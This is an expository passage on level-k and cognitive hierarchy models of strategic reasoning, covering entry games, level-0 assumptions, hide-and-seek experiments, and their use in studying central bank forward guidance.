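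Averaging over levels helps only a little, because total entry can take just two values, one for every demand below half and another for every demand above it. The next table compares this with the hierarchy model for a very large group and tau = 1.5. Both columns use the same shares of players at each level.

| Room in the market | Total entry, level-k model | Total entry, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
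| 10% | 41% | 11% |
| 30% | 41% | 36% |
| 40% | 41% | 41% |
| 60% | 59% | 59% |
| 70% | 59% | 64% |
| 90% | 59% | 89% |

In the hierarchy model, players at each level respond to everyone at lower levels, partly correcting their error. Suppose the market has room for 40 percent of players. Half of the level-0 players enter and level-1 players stay out, so 20 percent of these two groups enter. Level-2 players expect room in the market and enter, which raises the share to 45 percent. Level-3 players expect a full market and stay out, which lowers it to 39 percent. Level-4 players enter, and the final share is 41 percent. Camerer and colleagues compare this to a game in which players move in turn and see earlier moves, although everyone here decides at once.

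The match is not exact, mainly because of the level-0 players. With tau at 1.5, they make up 22 percent of players, and half of them enter even if the market has almost no room. The model therefore predicts too many entrants when demand is low and too few when it is high.

Crawford and colleagues think the level-k model could also produce smoother totals if players make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake would lower their payoff more. In most of the experiments, an entrant's payoff depends on how crowded the market is, so these mistakes would follow a pattern. But Crawford and colleagues doubt this would make the model fully accurate.

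### When entry rises smoothly with demand

Camerer and colleagues prove that total entry in the hierarchy model never falls as demand rises if

1 + 2τ ≥ e^τ,

which holds for tau up to about 1.25. The difficulty is at a demand of one half, where level-1 players switch from staying out to entering. Just below that point, the higher levels want to fill the gap that level 1 leaves. Just above it, they want to stay out because level 1 has entered. Total entry rises across this point if level-1 players are at least as numerous as all the higher levels together, and for the Poisson distribution that is the condition above.

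For slightly higher values of tau, the exception is tiny. When tau is 1.5, predicted entry is 50.2 percent when demand is just below half and 49.8 percent when it is just above. Camerer and colleagues suggest testing this with 100 or more players and demands of 49 and 51 percent, but even with that many players, a difference of less than half a percentage point would be hard to detect.

Daniel Kahneman ran pilot versions of the entry game in which players came close to the predicted numbers without communicating, and wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong list three regularities from such experiments. Entry closely follows demand, too many people enter when demand is low and too few when it is high, and many players follow a rough cut-off, staying out below some level of demand and entering above it. The hierarchy model produces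 all three, although its level-2 players do not follow a cut-off. With tau at 1.5, they enter when demand is between 20 and 50 percent, stay out between 50 and 80, and enter again above 80.

Camerer and colleagues also ran their own test with 48 students in groups of twelve. Each student played in markets with room for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 entrants, without seeing results between rounds. The hierarchy model's typical error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for equilibrium. But the best-fitting tau was 0.73, which puts 48 percent of players at level 0. This is hard to reconcile with Crawford and colleagues' finding that there are usually few or no real level-0 players. When Camerer and colleagues instead used a tau estimated from other kinds of games, the model's error was almost as large as equilibrium's.

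### Better coordination than in equilibrium

In these experiments, the number of entrants was often closer to demand than it would be if everyone entered at random with the equilibrium probability. Crawford and colleagues explain how players reasoning at different levels could produce this result, using a two-player game in which the market has room for one. If one player enters and the other stays out, the entrant earns a, which is greater than 1, and the other earns 1. If both enter or both stay out, they earn nothing.

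In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability a/(1 + a). If a is 3, each player enters 75 percent of the time, and exactly one enters 37.5 percent of the time. Each earns 0.75 on average, less than a player gets by staying out while the other enters.

In the level-k model, levels 1 and 3 enter and levels 2 and 4 stay out. If 60 percent of players are at odd levels, two random players coordinate 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of the time, more often than in equilibrium. A level-2 player who meets a level-1 player correctly predicts entry and stays out. Two level-2 players both stay out and earn nothing, so the benefit depends on players being at different levels. The model predicts that 60 percent of players enter whether the prize a is 1.1 or 100, but real players are likely to respond to its size.

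Goldfarb and Xiao applied a cognitive hierarchy model to companies that entered local US telephone markets after a 1996 law opened them to competition. Crawford and colleagues report that the model described the companies' choices much better than an equilibrium model with errors in 1998, but only slightly better in 2002. Managers with more experience or education chose markets with fewer competitors, and their companies were more likely to survive.

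Crawford and colleagues, discussing an earlier study of internet providers by Goldfarb and Yang, point out a problem with reading such estimates as measures of skill. In the hierarchy model, players at higher levels always have more accurate beliefs about the others, so successful companies have to be given high levels. The model cannot represent a manager who reasons well but overestimates competitors' reasoning, as many of the newspaper readers who saw the whole chain down to 0 did.

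## What level-0 players do, and what others expect of them

The researcher has to specify how level-0 players behave, and because all the higher levels follow from level 0, changing it can change every prediction of the model. The effect fades at higher levels in games where best responses shrink the distance between strategies. In a guessing game with a multiplier of two thirds, for example, starting from 50 instead of 100 lowers the predicted guess by 22 points at level 2, 4 points at level 6 and less than 1 point at level 10. Few people go beyond level 3, so the starting point still matters a great deal for the choices researchers observe.

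In other games, the effect of the level-0 assumption does not shrink at higher levels. If level 0 in the 11-20 game asks for 17 instead of 20, level 1 asks for 16 instead of 19, and every higher level is also three places further along the cycle of best responses.

### The usual starting points

Crawford and colleagues describe the usual random level 0 as a naive first guess about what others will do, made without considering their incentives. It is also convenient because a researcher can apply it to any game with a finite list of options without making further decisions.

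Another common assumption is that level-0 players choose the midpoint of the range, such as 50 in Nagel's game. When a player needs to predict only the average, her best response is the same whether she expects the midpoint or a random choice, but it can be very different when she needs to predict individual choices, as in the undercutting game.

Researchers also assume that level-0 players pick the option that stands out most. In the 11-20 game this is 20, the largest amount a player can be sure of getting. Crawford and colleagues add that in games where players send each other messages before choosing, level-0 senders usually tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe them. These assumptions are often sensible, but researchers must judge what stands out in each new game.

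A player's choice alone can't show whether researchers have judged her starting point correctly, because the choice also depends on how many steps of reasoning she took. In a guessing game where the target is two thirds of the average, someone who picks 38 may have taken one step from 57 or two steps from 85.5. To tell which, researchers need evidence of how she reached her number.

### Messages to a teammate

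To get this evidence, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, had people play the guessing game in anonymous teams of two, with p at two thirds. Each player sent her teammate a suggested number and a written message arguing for it. After reading each other's messages, both entered a final number, and the computer picked one at random as the team's choice. Teammates split the winnings equally, so a player who wanted her team to do well had a reason to explain her thinking clearly. She wrote before seeing her teammate's message, so it couldn't have influenced her.

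Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 72 students at the University of Virginia. Two research assistants who knew the level-k model read each message without seeing the suggested number. They noted any starting point the player mentioned and the lowest level that fitted the message. After seeing the number, they noted the highest level that fitted both the message and the number. The researchers counted a player as level 0 only if both levels were 0. The table compares the results with the original data, as Wang and colleagues report them.

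| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Average suggested number, all players | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| Players whose starting point was clear | 36 | 35 |
| Average starting point | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Standard deviation of starting points | 12.3 | 21.3 |
| Share who started from exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |
| Players classed as level 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Average number suggested by level-0 players | 62.4 | 49.8 |

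The two groups started from similar numbers on average, although the American students varied more. In the replication, 15 percent of players were at level 0. Wang and colleagues put the original share at about a fifth, while Burchardi and Penczynski estimated that about a third of their players did not think strategically. Burchardi and Penczynski also report that the original average starting point did not differ significantly from 50, but Wang and colleagues find that it was significantly higher than 50.

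This disagreement hardly matters for predictions. If players start from 57.6 instead of 50, level 1 picks 38.4 instead of 33.3, and level 2 picks 25.6 instead of 22.2. Burchardi and Penczynski suggested that the multiplier of two thirds might draw attention to numbers around 67. If so, a multiplier of one third should pull the starting point below 50, but it averaged 54 when the replication used that multiplier. However, the students had just played the two-thirds version, which may have influenced them.

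Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the numbers that level-0 players suggested and the numbers others expected of them, and the same was true of the original data. The replication is weak evidence that the two match, because an average based on eleven people could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Only about half the players revealed a starting point, and the others may have had different ones. Even so, the messages support the usual assumption for this game, since many people do start from 50 and the rest start from numbers that average not much more.

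### The 11-20 game in a different order

The model performed much worse on a version of the 11-20 game. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, put the ten amounts in a row of boxes. Each player picked a box and received the amount in it, plus 20 points if that box was immediately to the left of the other player's. They arranged the amounts in three ways, always with 20 on the far right.

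| Version | Amounts from left to right |
|---|---|
| Basic | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |
| Moderate | 14, 13, 12, 11, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 20 |
| Extreme | 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20 |

If level 0 takes 20, each higher level takes the box immediately to the left of the previous level's choice, however the amounts are ordered. In the Extreme version, level 1 therefore takes 11, for a total of 31 with the bonus, level 2 takes 12, and so on. Level 9 is the first to take 19.

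In Zurich, 72 students played all three versions with amounts from 11 to 20, and 72 others played similar games with amounts from 1 to 10. In the first group, 77 percent of choices in the Basic version were at levels 1 to 3, much as in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment. In the Extreme version, choices concentrated on 19 and 20. If level 0 takes 20, the students who chose 19 were at level 9, although almost nobody gets beyond level 3 in other experiments.

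Goeree and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Asking for 19 instead of 20 costs one point and might win 20. It is a good bet for anyone who thinks that the other player might choose the box containing 18, even by mistake. To model this, they assume that players make errors at every step of reasoning and expect others to make them too. A player picks each box with a probability proportional to

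e^(expected payoff / μ),

where μ measures the noise. If μ is 0, she always picks the best box, and if μ is very large, she picks at random. Level 0 picks at random, level 1 responds to that with some noise, and level 2 responds to level 1's noisy choices, again with noise. This is a version of noisy introspection, one of the models that Breitmoser applied to the guessing game.

Goeree and colleagues estimate μ at 1.86. With that value, a level-1 player in the Extreme version takes 19 about 34 percent of the time and takes 18 and 20 about 20 percent of the time each. A level-2 player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will take 18, so her expected payoff from 19 is 19 + 20 × 0.20, or about 23. She takes 19 about 62 percent of the time. So 19 is the most common choice after only one or two steps of reasoning.

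The researchers compared the models by fitting each one to the Basic version with 11 to 20 and using it to predict choices in the other five games. They also asked students to guess how many of the other 23 people in the room would pick each box, and tested how well the models predicted these guesses in all six games. On their scale, a model scores 0 if it predicts as well as assuming random choices, and 100 if it predicts as well as knowing the overall frequencies.

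| Model | Choices | Guesses about others |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, level 0 takes 20, all errors equally likely | 17 | −6 |
| Level-k, level 0 takes 20, costly errors rarer | 60 | −5 |
| Level-k, random level 0, all errors equally likely | 39 | −2 |
| Level-k, random level 0, costly errors rarer | 49 | −1 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 79 | 66 |
| Noisy introspection | 81 | 64 |

Different assumptions about level 0 changed the level-k model's score for choices by 11 to 22 points, but no version came close to the models in which players expect errors. Even Nash equilibrium scored 63 when errors that lose more payoff were assumed to be rarer.

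The scores for guesses about others are weaker evidence against this kind of model than they seem. A level-k player is sure that everyone else is one level below her, but most students spread their guesses over three to seven boxes. A player in the cognitive hierarchy model expects opponents at several levels, so she would spread her guesses too. Goeree and colleagues did not test that model because they expected it to perform much like some of the models they did test.

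### Expected and actual level-0 choices

The students in the 2026 replication also played the rearranged games, with messages to a teammate. Their choices in the Extreme version were similar to those in Zurich. Of the 72 students, 47 suggested 19 or 20, and 34 of those 47 mentioned wanting a safe payoff. Wang and colleagues classed 31 of the 72 as level 0, compared with 11 in the guessing game and 13 in the Basic version. Practice may explain part of the difference from the Basic version, because the students played the Extreme version first.

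Of the 31 level-0 players, 12 (39 percent) suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the rest suggested amounts from 12 to 18. The 21 other players who revealed what they expected of level 0 put an average weight of 70 percent on 20, compared with the actual 39 percent. The difference is statistically significant, so players in this game overestimated how often level-0 players would choose 20.

Wang and colleagues say the level-0 choices could also explain the results. The best response to the choices that the 31 level-0 players actually suggested is 19. The best response to 19 is 20, because there is no box to the left of 19. The two popular choices would then be levels 1 and 2, not levels 9 and 0.

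However, players were responding to what they expected level-0 players to do. Asking for 11 pays more than a safe 20 if the chance that the other player takes 20 is above 45 percent. The share of level-0 players who took 20 was below 45 percent, but players on average expected it to be well above that. A player who held this average belief would expect to earn about 25 points from 11 and about 21 from 19, so she should choose 11. Wang and colleagues' explanation therefore works only for players whose expectations differed from the average, or who settled for a smaller but safer amount.

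A random level 0 also leads levels 1 and 2 to choose 19 and 20 in the Extreme version. In the Moderate version, it leads level 1 to choose 19, in the fifth box, and level 2 to choose 11, in the fourth. But in the replication, at least half of the final choices in the Moderate version were in the last three boxes, which correspond to levels 0 to 2 if level 0 takes 20. Assuming a random level 0 therefore helps in the Extreme version but does badly in the Moderate one.

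The messages may also help explain why people's levels seem to change so much between games. In the replication, the levels inferred from students' choices in the guessing game and in the Extreme version were uncorrelated (−0.02). When Wang and colleagues used the levels from the messages instead, the correlation was about 0.26, though with so few students it was not quite significant at the 5 percent level. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from researchers assuming the wrong starting point.

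### Hiding places that stand out

In hide-and-seek, one player hides a prize in one of several boxes, and the other opens one box to look for it. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller ran versions with four boxes in a row, marked for example A, B, A, A. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each box with probability 25 percent whatever the labels, and the seeker wins a quarter of the time. In the experiments, the labels affected what players chose.

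*Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) combined six such experiments, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers in total. Some experiments used other labels, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, and the paper treated 3 as the equivalent of the central A. Hiders chose the central A 37 percent of the time, more than any other box, and seekers looked there 46 percent of the time. In one experiment, a seeker paired with a randomly chosen hider would have found the prize 32 percent of the time.

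A random level 0 can't explain this pattern. If the opponent picks every box equally often, all boxes are equally good for level 1, so each box is still chosen 25 percent of the time. Crawford and Iriberri therefore assumed that level 0 tends to pick boxes that stand out, B for its label and the two end boxes for their position. In the best-fitting version, level 0 favours the ends over B. The table shows the choices at each level and the estimated share of players at that level. Players choose at random between equally good boxes.

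| Level | Share of players | Hider picks | Seeker picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | central A | either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | central A |
| 3 | 24% | B or either end | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | either end | B or either end |

All level-1 hiders and half of the level-2 hiders choose the central A, 35 percent of hiders in total. All level-2 seekers and half of the level-3 seekers look there, 44 percent of seekers in total. The model thus explains why the central box is popular and why seekers choose it more often than hiders, without assuming that the two roles think differently. Quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, predicts 25 percent for every box. If players also like or dislike the boxes that stand out, and these preferences are equally strong in both roles, it predicts that hiders choose the central box more often than seekers.

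A model in which level 0 *avoids* the boxes that stand out fits the data slightly better than Crawford and Iriberri's preferred model, in which level 0 favours them. They rejected it because they found it implausible and because it predicted less well when they fitted the models to one experiment and used them to predict the others. They also applied their preferred model to two similar games from other studies, with new judgements about which labels stand out, and it predicted one well and the other fairly well. The choices alone therefore did not show whether level 0 seeks or avoids noticeable boxes, and the researchers relied partly on their own judgement.

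### From one game to the next

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior*, tested whether a single level 0 could explain choices in several games with the same labels. In each game, two players saw the same row of four or eight labeled boxes, one of which was the odd one out, as in "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike". In a coordination game, both players won if they picked the same box. In a discoordination game, both won if they picked different boxes. The third game was hide-and-seek. The 280 participants got no feedback until the end.

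Choices in the coordination game reveal level 0's favourite box. A level-1 player tries to match level 0 by picking that box, and every higher level picks it too. The odd box was the most common choice in 35 of the 36 rows, and on average more than three quarters of players chose it. If level 0 behaves the same way in the other games, it must favour the odd box there too. The next table shows who else should pick that box.

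| Level | Discoordination player | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another box | another box | odd box |
| 2 | odd box | another box | another box |
| 3 | another box | odd box | another box |
| 4 | odd box | odd box | odd box |

In the model, at least one of the three roles picks the odd box at every level, so the average rate of choosing it across the roles should be at least a third, whatever the share of players at each level. The observed average was 22 percent with four boxes and 16 percent with eight. If players made as many errors as they did in the coordination game, the minimum would still be 31 percent with four boxes and 28 percent with eight. The model also predicts that the number of boxes makes no difference, but hiders chose the odd box 15 percent of the time with four boxes and 9 percent with eight.

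Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also argue that Crawford and Iriberri's success was less impressive than it seemed. They counted 18 patterns that the hide-and-seek data could have shown, defined by which box was most popular in each role and which role's players favoured their box more. A plausible version of the model can produce seven of them.

In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) replied that even a naive player can tell a coordination game from hide-and-seek, so there is no reason to expect the same level 0 in both. He also pointed to evidence that people often approach coordination games through "team reasoning", in which each player looks for the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. This isn't level-k reasoning, so the coordination game wouldn't reveal level 0. He argued, too, that the 18 patterns are not equally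 likely. In the other models, hiders and seekers think alike, so those models can't explain why seekers favour the central box more.

The reply weakens the test, but a common level 0 still does not fit the other three roles. Even if we ignore the coordination game and assume that level 0 avoids the odd box, two of the three roles pick that box at levels 1, 2 and 3, and none does at level 4. For the three roles to pick it 22 percent of the time on average, about two thirds of players would have to be at level 4. A random level 0 fits no better, since it predicts that hiders and seekers choose the odd box equally often. With eight boxes, seekers chose it about three times as often as hiders.

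Another way to test the model is to measure which options stand out before fitting anything. In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff (2017) asked 405 people to click on one of four boxes marked A, B, A, A, with nothing at stake. From left to right, the boxes received 21, 38, 35 and 6 percent of the clicks, so the last A stood out least, not the central one. If level 0 follows these percentages, no mixture of levels leads more than a third of seekers to the central A, but 46 percent looked there in the hide-and-seek experiments. In *Elicited salience and salience-based level-k*, Wolff (2016) tried nine ways of measuring what stands out, and none gave the pattern that the model needs. Wolff (2017) restored the fit to hide-and-seek by letting players prefer noticeable boxes when payoffs were equal, but the revised model still failed in a discoordination game.

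Goeree and colleagues compare adjusting level 0 to each game to "doing theory with a dummy variable", meaning that the researcher adds a term for each case the theory doesn't explain. The model then describes choices after the fact, and its success in one game is little evidence that it will predict choices in the next. Adjusting level 0 also makes the levels uncertain, since a choice of 19 is level 9 with one starting point and level 1 with another.

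The drawback is smallest in games like Nagel's, where options differ mainly in size and the usual starting point of 50 roughly matches what players write. It is largest where the labels or order of options matter. Crawford doubts that a general theory of what stands out is possible, and suggests mapping which games lead people to use level-k reasoning and which lead them to use team reasoning. Until that mapping exists, a researcher predicting choices in a new game where labels or order matter has to fix level 0 beforehand, from judgement or a separate measurement like Wolff's, and risk being wrong at every level.

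## Promises about interest rates: the same question in macroeconomics

For a whole economy, an obvious candidate for level 0 is that people expect output and prices to carry on as before. Macroeconomists have used this starting point to study central banks' announcements, because many economists find the standard theory's predictions about these announcements hard to believe.

### Spending as a guess about other people's spending

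A household's income comes from what other households spend. How much it should spend today depends on the income it expects in the coming years, and therefore on how much it expects others to spend. A firm that changes its prices only occasionally faces a similar problem, because its best price depends on what its competitors will charge until its next change. Households and firms are thus playing something like a guessing game with millions of players, except that they have to predict a number for every future quarter and aren't told the rules.

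The macroeconomic counterpart of Nash equilibrium is perfect-foresight equilibrium, a path of output, prices and interest rates that comes true if everyone expects it and responds in the best way. Economists often assume such an equilibrium when they work out the effects of forward guidance, a central bank's promise about future interest rates. Several central banks made such promises after the 2008 financial crisis, when short-term rates were near zero and could hardly go lower. They hoped that the prospect of cheap credit in the future would lead people to spend more right away.

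Under perfect foresight, the standard model predicts that the effects of promising to keep rates at zero grow explosively as the promise gets longer. Yet a promise to keep them there for ever can have the opposite effect. In the long run, the interest rate equals the real return on savings plus inflation. If the real return is 1.2 percent, a rate of zero for ever is consistent only with prices that eventually fall by 1.2 percent a year. Some economists concluded that low rates cause low inflation, a view called "neo-Fisherian" after the economist Irving Fisher.

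García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019), in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, argue that both predictions come from assuming perfect foresight in situations where people could not plausibly reason their way to it. The numbers below come from an earlier version, García-Schmidt and Woodford (2015).

### Revising beliefs a little at a time

García-Schmidt and Woodford replace perfect foresight with what they call reflective equilibrium. In their model, people believe the central bank's promise and know how the economy works, but still have to figure out what the promise means for output and inflation. They reason as follows:

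1. Start with the forecasts that would have been right without the promise, such as normal output and 2 percent inflation in every quarter.
2. Work out what would happen if people held these forecasts on average and the central bank kept its promise.
3. Work out which forecasts would be correct if that happened.
4. Move the average forecast a small part of the way towards the correct one, and go back to step 2.
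5. Stop at some point and act on the forecasts reached so far.

The degree of reflection, n, measures how far this process goes before people stop. Suppose for simplicity that people need to forecast only one number. If x is the average forecast and B(x) is the outcome when people act on it, the forecast changes with n at the rate

dx/dn = B(x) − x.

It stops changing only when the forecast equals the outcome, which is perfect foresight.

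An ordinary level-k thinker replaces a forecast x with B(x) in a single jump. The difference between jumping and revising gradually matters most when a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome. With the linear rule B(x) = c + bx, jumps converge only if b is between −1 and 1. Gradual revision converges whenever b is below 1, because the distance from equilibrium at stage n is e^(−(1−b)n) times the starting distance. The table compares the two processes for an equilibrium of 40 and a starting forecast of 50.

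| b | After 2 jumps | After 4 jumps | Gradual, n = 2 | Gradual, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| −1 | 50 | 50 | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| −1.5 | 62.5 | 90.6 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 | 62.5 | 90.6 | 67.2 | 113.9 |

Gradual revision thus removes the cycles and the growing swings, but it does not help when b is above 1.

García-Schmidt and Woodford show that their process gives the same average forecast as a population of level-k thinkers whose levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean n. If n is 2, for example, about 14 percent of people keep the starting forecast, 27 percent make one jump, 27 percent make two, 18 percent make three and 14 percent make more. As in the cognitive hierarchy model, the errors of odd and even levels largely cancel when b is negative. The degree of reflection plays much the same role as tau, although each of these thinkers expects everyone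 else to be exactly one level below them.

García-Schmidt and Woodford prefer gradual revision because growing swings require strange reasoning. A person would have to be sure that everyone is at level 9, then conclude that everyone is at level 10, although the two beliefs lead to completely different forecasts.

### Guesnerie's test

Roger Guesnerie, from whom Nagel learned of the guessing game, had already studied in 1992 whether people can reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone, and he called an equilibrium "eductively" stable if they can. His test covers every outcome that people could justify with an endless chain of best responses, whatever they believe at the start.

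Suppose everyone knows that a number will be between 20 and 60, and that it will equal 60 minus half the average forecast. Forecasts between 20 and 60 then lead to a number between 30 and 50. Anyone who realises that others know this can narrow the range to between 35 and 45, and repeating the reasoning leaves only 40. If the number instead equals 100 minus 1.5 times the average forecast, the equilibrium is still 40, but forecasts between 20 and 60 lead to a number between 10 and 70. The same reasoning then can't narrow the original range, so the equilibrium fails the test.

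In this one-number case, an equilibrium passes Guesnerie's test under the same condition that makes level-k jumps converge. According to García-Schmidt and Woodford, Guesnerie found in 2008 that perfect foresight usually fails the test even under ordinary monetary policy. They consider the test too strict, because the failure depends on people who expect high inflation only because they think others expect low inflation, who think others expect high inflation, and so on. In the example with 1.5, gradual revision still leads to 40.

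### Promises for two years, fifteen years and for ever

In normal times, central banks roughly follow a Taylor rule. They raise interest rates when inflation or output rises, and by more than the rise in inflation. If people expect higher inflation, they also expect the bank to raise rates enough to make borrowing more expensive in real terms, which holds back spending and keeps inflation below what they expected. García-Schmidt and Woodford prove that, under such a rule, gradually revising forecasts converges to a perfect-foresight equilibrium from a wide range of starting forecasts.

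It also converges if the bank fixes the rate for a limited time and then returns to its rule. This is similar to repeated deletion, because people can reason backwards from a fixed end. Suppose the rate will be zero for eight quarters. In the eighth quarter, people need to forecast only normal times, so their starting forecasts are already right. In the seventh, they need one jump to account for the eighth. In the first, they need seven. If the promise lasts 15 years, or 60 quarters, they need up to 59.

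The table shows the results for the first quarter of such a promise, in an economy where the normal interest rate is about 3.2 percent.

| Promise and outcome | n = 2 | n = 4 | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years: rise in output, as a share of the perfect-foresight rise | 86% | about 97% | 100% |
| 15 years: output, as a multiple of its normal level | 1.7 | 3 | 78 |
| 15 years: annual inflation | 10.6% | 31.5% | 442% |

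Perfect foresight is a good approximation for the two-year promise, even if people reason only two steps on average, but it is useless for the 15-year promise. García-Schmidt and Woodford do not consider any of the 15-year figures realistic, since the model is accurate only for small changes. They also note that no central bank had made a promise of this kind for more than about two years ahead. They use the example to show how fast the two methods diverge.

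Perfect foresight still predicts the right direction for the effects of limited promises. García-Schmidt and Woodford prove that, for any n above 0, a longer promise of low rates raises both output and inflation as long as nothing else is expected to depress the economy after the original promise ends. But the total effect is limited for any given n, so a promise may not end a slump. In one of their examples, a shock on the scale of the Great Depression cuts output by more than 30 percent. If n is only 0.1, a deliberately low value, even a promise to keep the rate at zero forever does not prevent output from falling in the first quarter.

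If the bank fixes the rate forever, there is no final quarter from which to work backwards, and gradual revision of expectations generally fails to converge. Suppose the rate is zero and people start from a normal expectation of 2 percent inflation. The real interest rate is then minus 2 percent, so people spend heavily and firms raise prices by more than 2 percent. People who work this out expect higher inflation, which makes borrowing look even cheaper. Each round takes them further from the neo-Fisherian equilibrium, in which prices fall by 1.2 percent a year, just as forecasts move away from 40 in the table when b is 1.5. García-Schmidt and Woodford (2018) prove this in the online appendix to their article.

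Convergence can also be too slow to matter. In another example, the bank keeps its Taylor rule but, for 50 years, aims for lower rates at any given level of inflation and output. Reflective equilibrium then comes close to perfect foresight only when n is around 20. At n = 2, output rises by many times the perfect-foresight amount and inflation by only a fraction of it. Discrete jumps between levels would do much worse. If the change were permanent, the paper's parameters imply that one part of people's forecasts would overshoot by a factor of about 30 at every level. People who expected a permanent boom would also expect permanently higher interest rates, and would cut their spending enough to turn the boom into a slump.

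### Households that cannot borrow

*Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets* (Farhi and Werning, 2019) uses ordinary level-k jumps to study why promises about distant interest rates might have weak effects. In most of the paper, prices do not change, so households need to forecast only their income. Level-1 households know the new path of interest rates but expect income to stay as it was. Level-2 households expect the income that level-1 spending would produce, and so on. Under perfect foresight, a rate cut four years away raises spending today as much as an immediate cut.

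A promised rate cut affects spending both directly and through income. A cut in four years makes it worthwhile to save less and spend more from now on. This direct effect is weaker the further away the cut is, because households discount the distant future. But if everyone spends more until the cut, everyone's income is higher over that time too, and the longer the wait, the more this adds. In the basic model, the growing income effect exactly offsets the weakening direct effect. Lorenzoni (2018), in a conference discussion of the paper, also points out that the direct effect fades with distance, until today's spending depends only on expected income.

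Level-1 households ignore the income effect and respond only to the direct effect of a rate cut. With an interest rate of 2 percent, the direct effect of a cut in four years is still 92 percent of the effect of an immediate cut. It is much smaller if households often reach a limit on how much they can borrow, because a household that expects to be unable to borrow in a year or two has little reason to respond to a rate four years away.

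For one version of the model, Farhi and Werning derive a formula for the effect of a future cut as a share of the effect of an immediate one. At level k it is

e^(−z) × (1 + z + z²/2! + … + z^(k−1)/(k−1)!),

where z is the number of years until the cut, multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly frequency with which households reach their borrowing limit. The formula assumes that households have no assets to sell when they run short. The table shows the results for an interest rate of 2 percent and, in the columns with limits, a frequency of 15 percent.

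| Level | 4 years ahead, no limits | 4 years ahead, limits | 10 years ahead, no limits | 10 years ahead, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 51% | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 100% | 85% | 98% | 49% |
| 3 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| Perfect foresight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Farhi and Werning chose a version of the model in which borrowing limits make no difference under perfect foresight, so that any weakening comes from combining limits with finite levels. Households with limits respond less to distant rates, but they also spend more of any extra income, which raises other households' income more, and in this version the two effects cancel out. Limits and finite levels each have little effect alone, but together they can halve the effect of a promise about rates four years ahead.

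This conclusion depends heavily on people being at level 1. At level 2, the cut in four years has 85 percent of the full effect, even with borrowing limits. Farhi and Werning also simulated a more detailed model in which households save in case their income falls, and about 15 percent of them are at their borrowing limit. At level 1, a cut in four years again had about half the effect of an immediate cut, but at level 2 and above, its effect was close to that under perfect foresight. They point out that convergence need not be this fast and that it is slower when more households are at their limit.

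When prices can change, promises about distant interest rates are even more powerful under perfect foresight, because higher spending raises inflation, which lowers the real cost of borrowing and raises spending again. Level-1 households do not expect this inflation, so they spend the same as when prices are fixed. As the level rises, the model converges to perfect foresight only if the central bank responds strongly enough to inflation. This agrees with the results of García-Schmidt and Woodford, who model the steps of reasoning differently.

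### Do laboratory levels apply to an economy?

Farhi and Werning justify low levels mainly with laboratory experiments, which almost always find levels between 0 and 3. They also cite field studies that found levels of 2 or below, including one of a Swedish lottery and one of a million games of rock-paper-scissors. These estimates support the view that few people reason their way to perfect foresight. But they don't settle whether forward guidance is weak, because the model's predictions for levels 1 and 2 differ so much.

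Participants in a laboratory hear the rules before they play, whereas nobody explains to households how their spending affects inflation. Farhi and Werning argue, plausibly, that people should reason even less in an economy because it is more complicated than a guessing game. But even a level-1 household in their model understands the path of interest rates and plans its spending around it for the rest of its life, which many real households may not do. People's levels also often change from one game to another, so it is unclear whether they carry over from a game to an economy.

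Learning-to-forecast experiments are closer to the economic problem. Participants predict a price in each round, and a computer calculates the actual price from their predictions. *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, by George Evans, Christopher Gibbs and Bruce McGough, combines level-k reasoning with learning from past prices. In their model, level-0 forecasts adjust to the prices people have seen, and people change their depth of reasoning when another depth would have predicted better. The model predicts when and how fast prices converge, and their experiments supported its predictions.

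They also studied announced changes, the laboratory counterpart of forward guidance. Someone who only learns from past prices won't change her forecast until the price moves, while someone who reasons about others can respond to the announcement. But participants in such experiments see the actual price after every round, so a good forecast in a later round is weak evidence of how well people can work out the effects of an unfamiliar promise beforehand.

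García-Schmidt and Woodford expect people to get closer to perfect foresight as they see the effects of a new policy. This would look like a rise in n even if nobody reasoned more deeply, which is what Nagel concluded about the later rounds of her experiment. A level measured in a single unfamiliar game should therefore describe people's first response to a promise better than their response several years later. Levels may also differ between groups. Farhi and Werning suggest that financial traders reason further than households, and households' spending is what matters in their model.

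Other economists explain the weakness of forward guidance without assuming limited reasoning. In some models, people pay too little attention to interest rates, hear about changes late, or do not know what others have heard. Farhi and Werning object that interest rates on long-term bonds respond quickly to central banks' announcements, so the news reaches people. But bond prices reflect what traders know, and many households may not have heard the announcement. A weak spending response is therefore consistent with either level-1 reasoning or inattention. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what households expected to happen to interest rates and to their own incomes.

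## Language models as players of the guessing game

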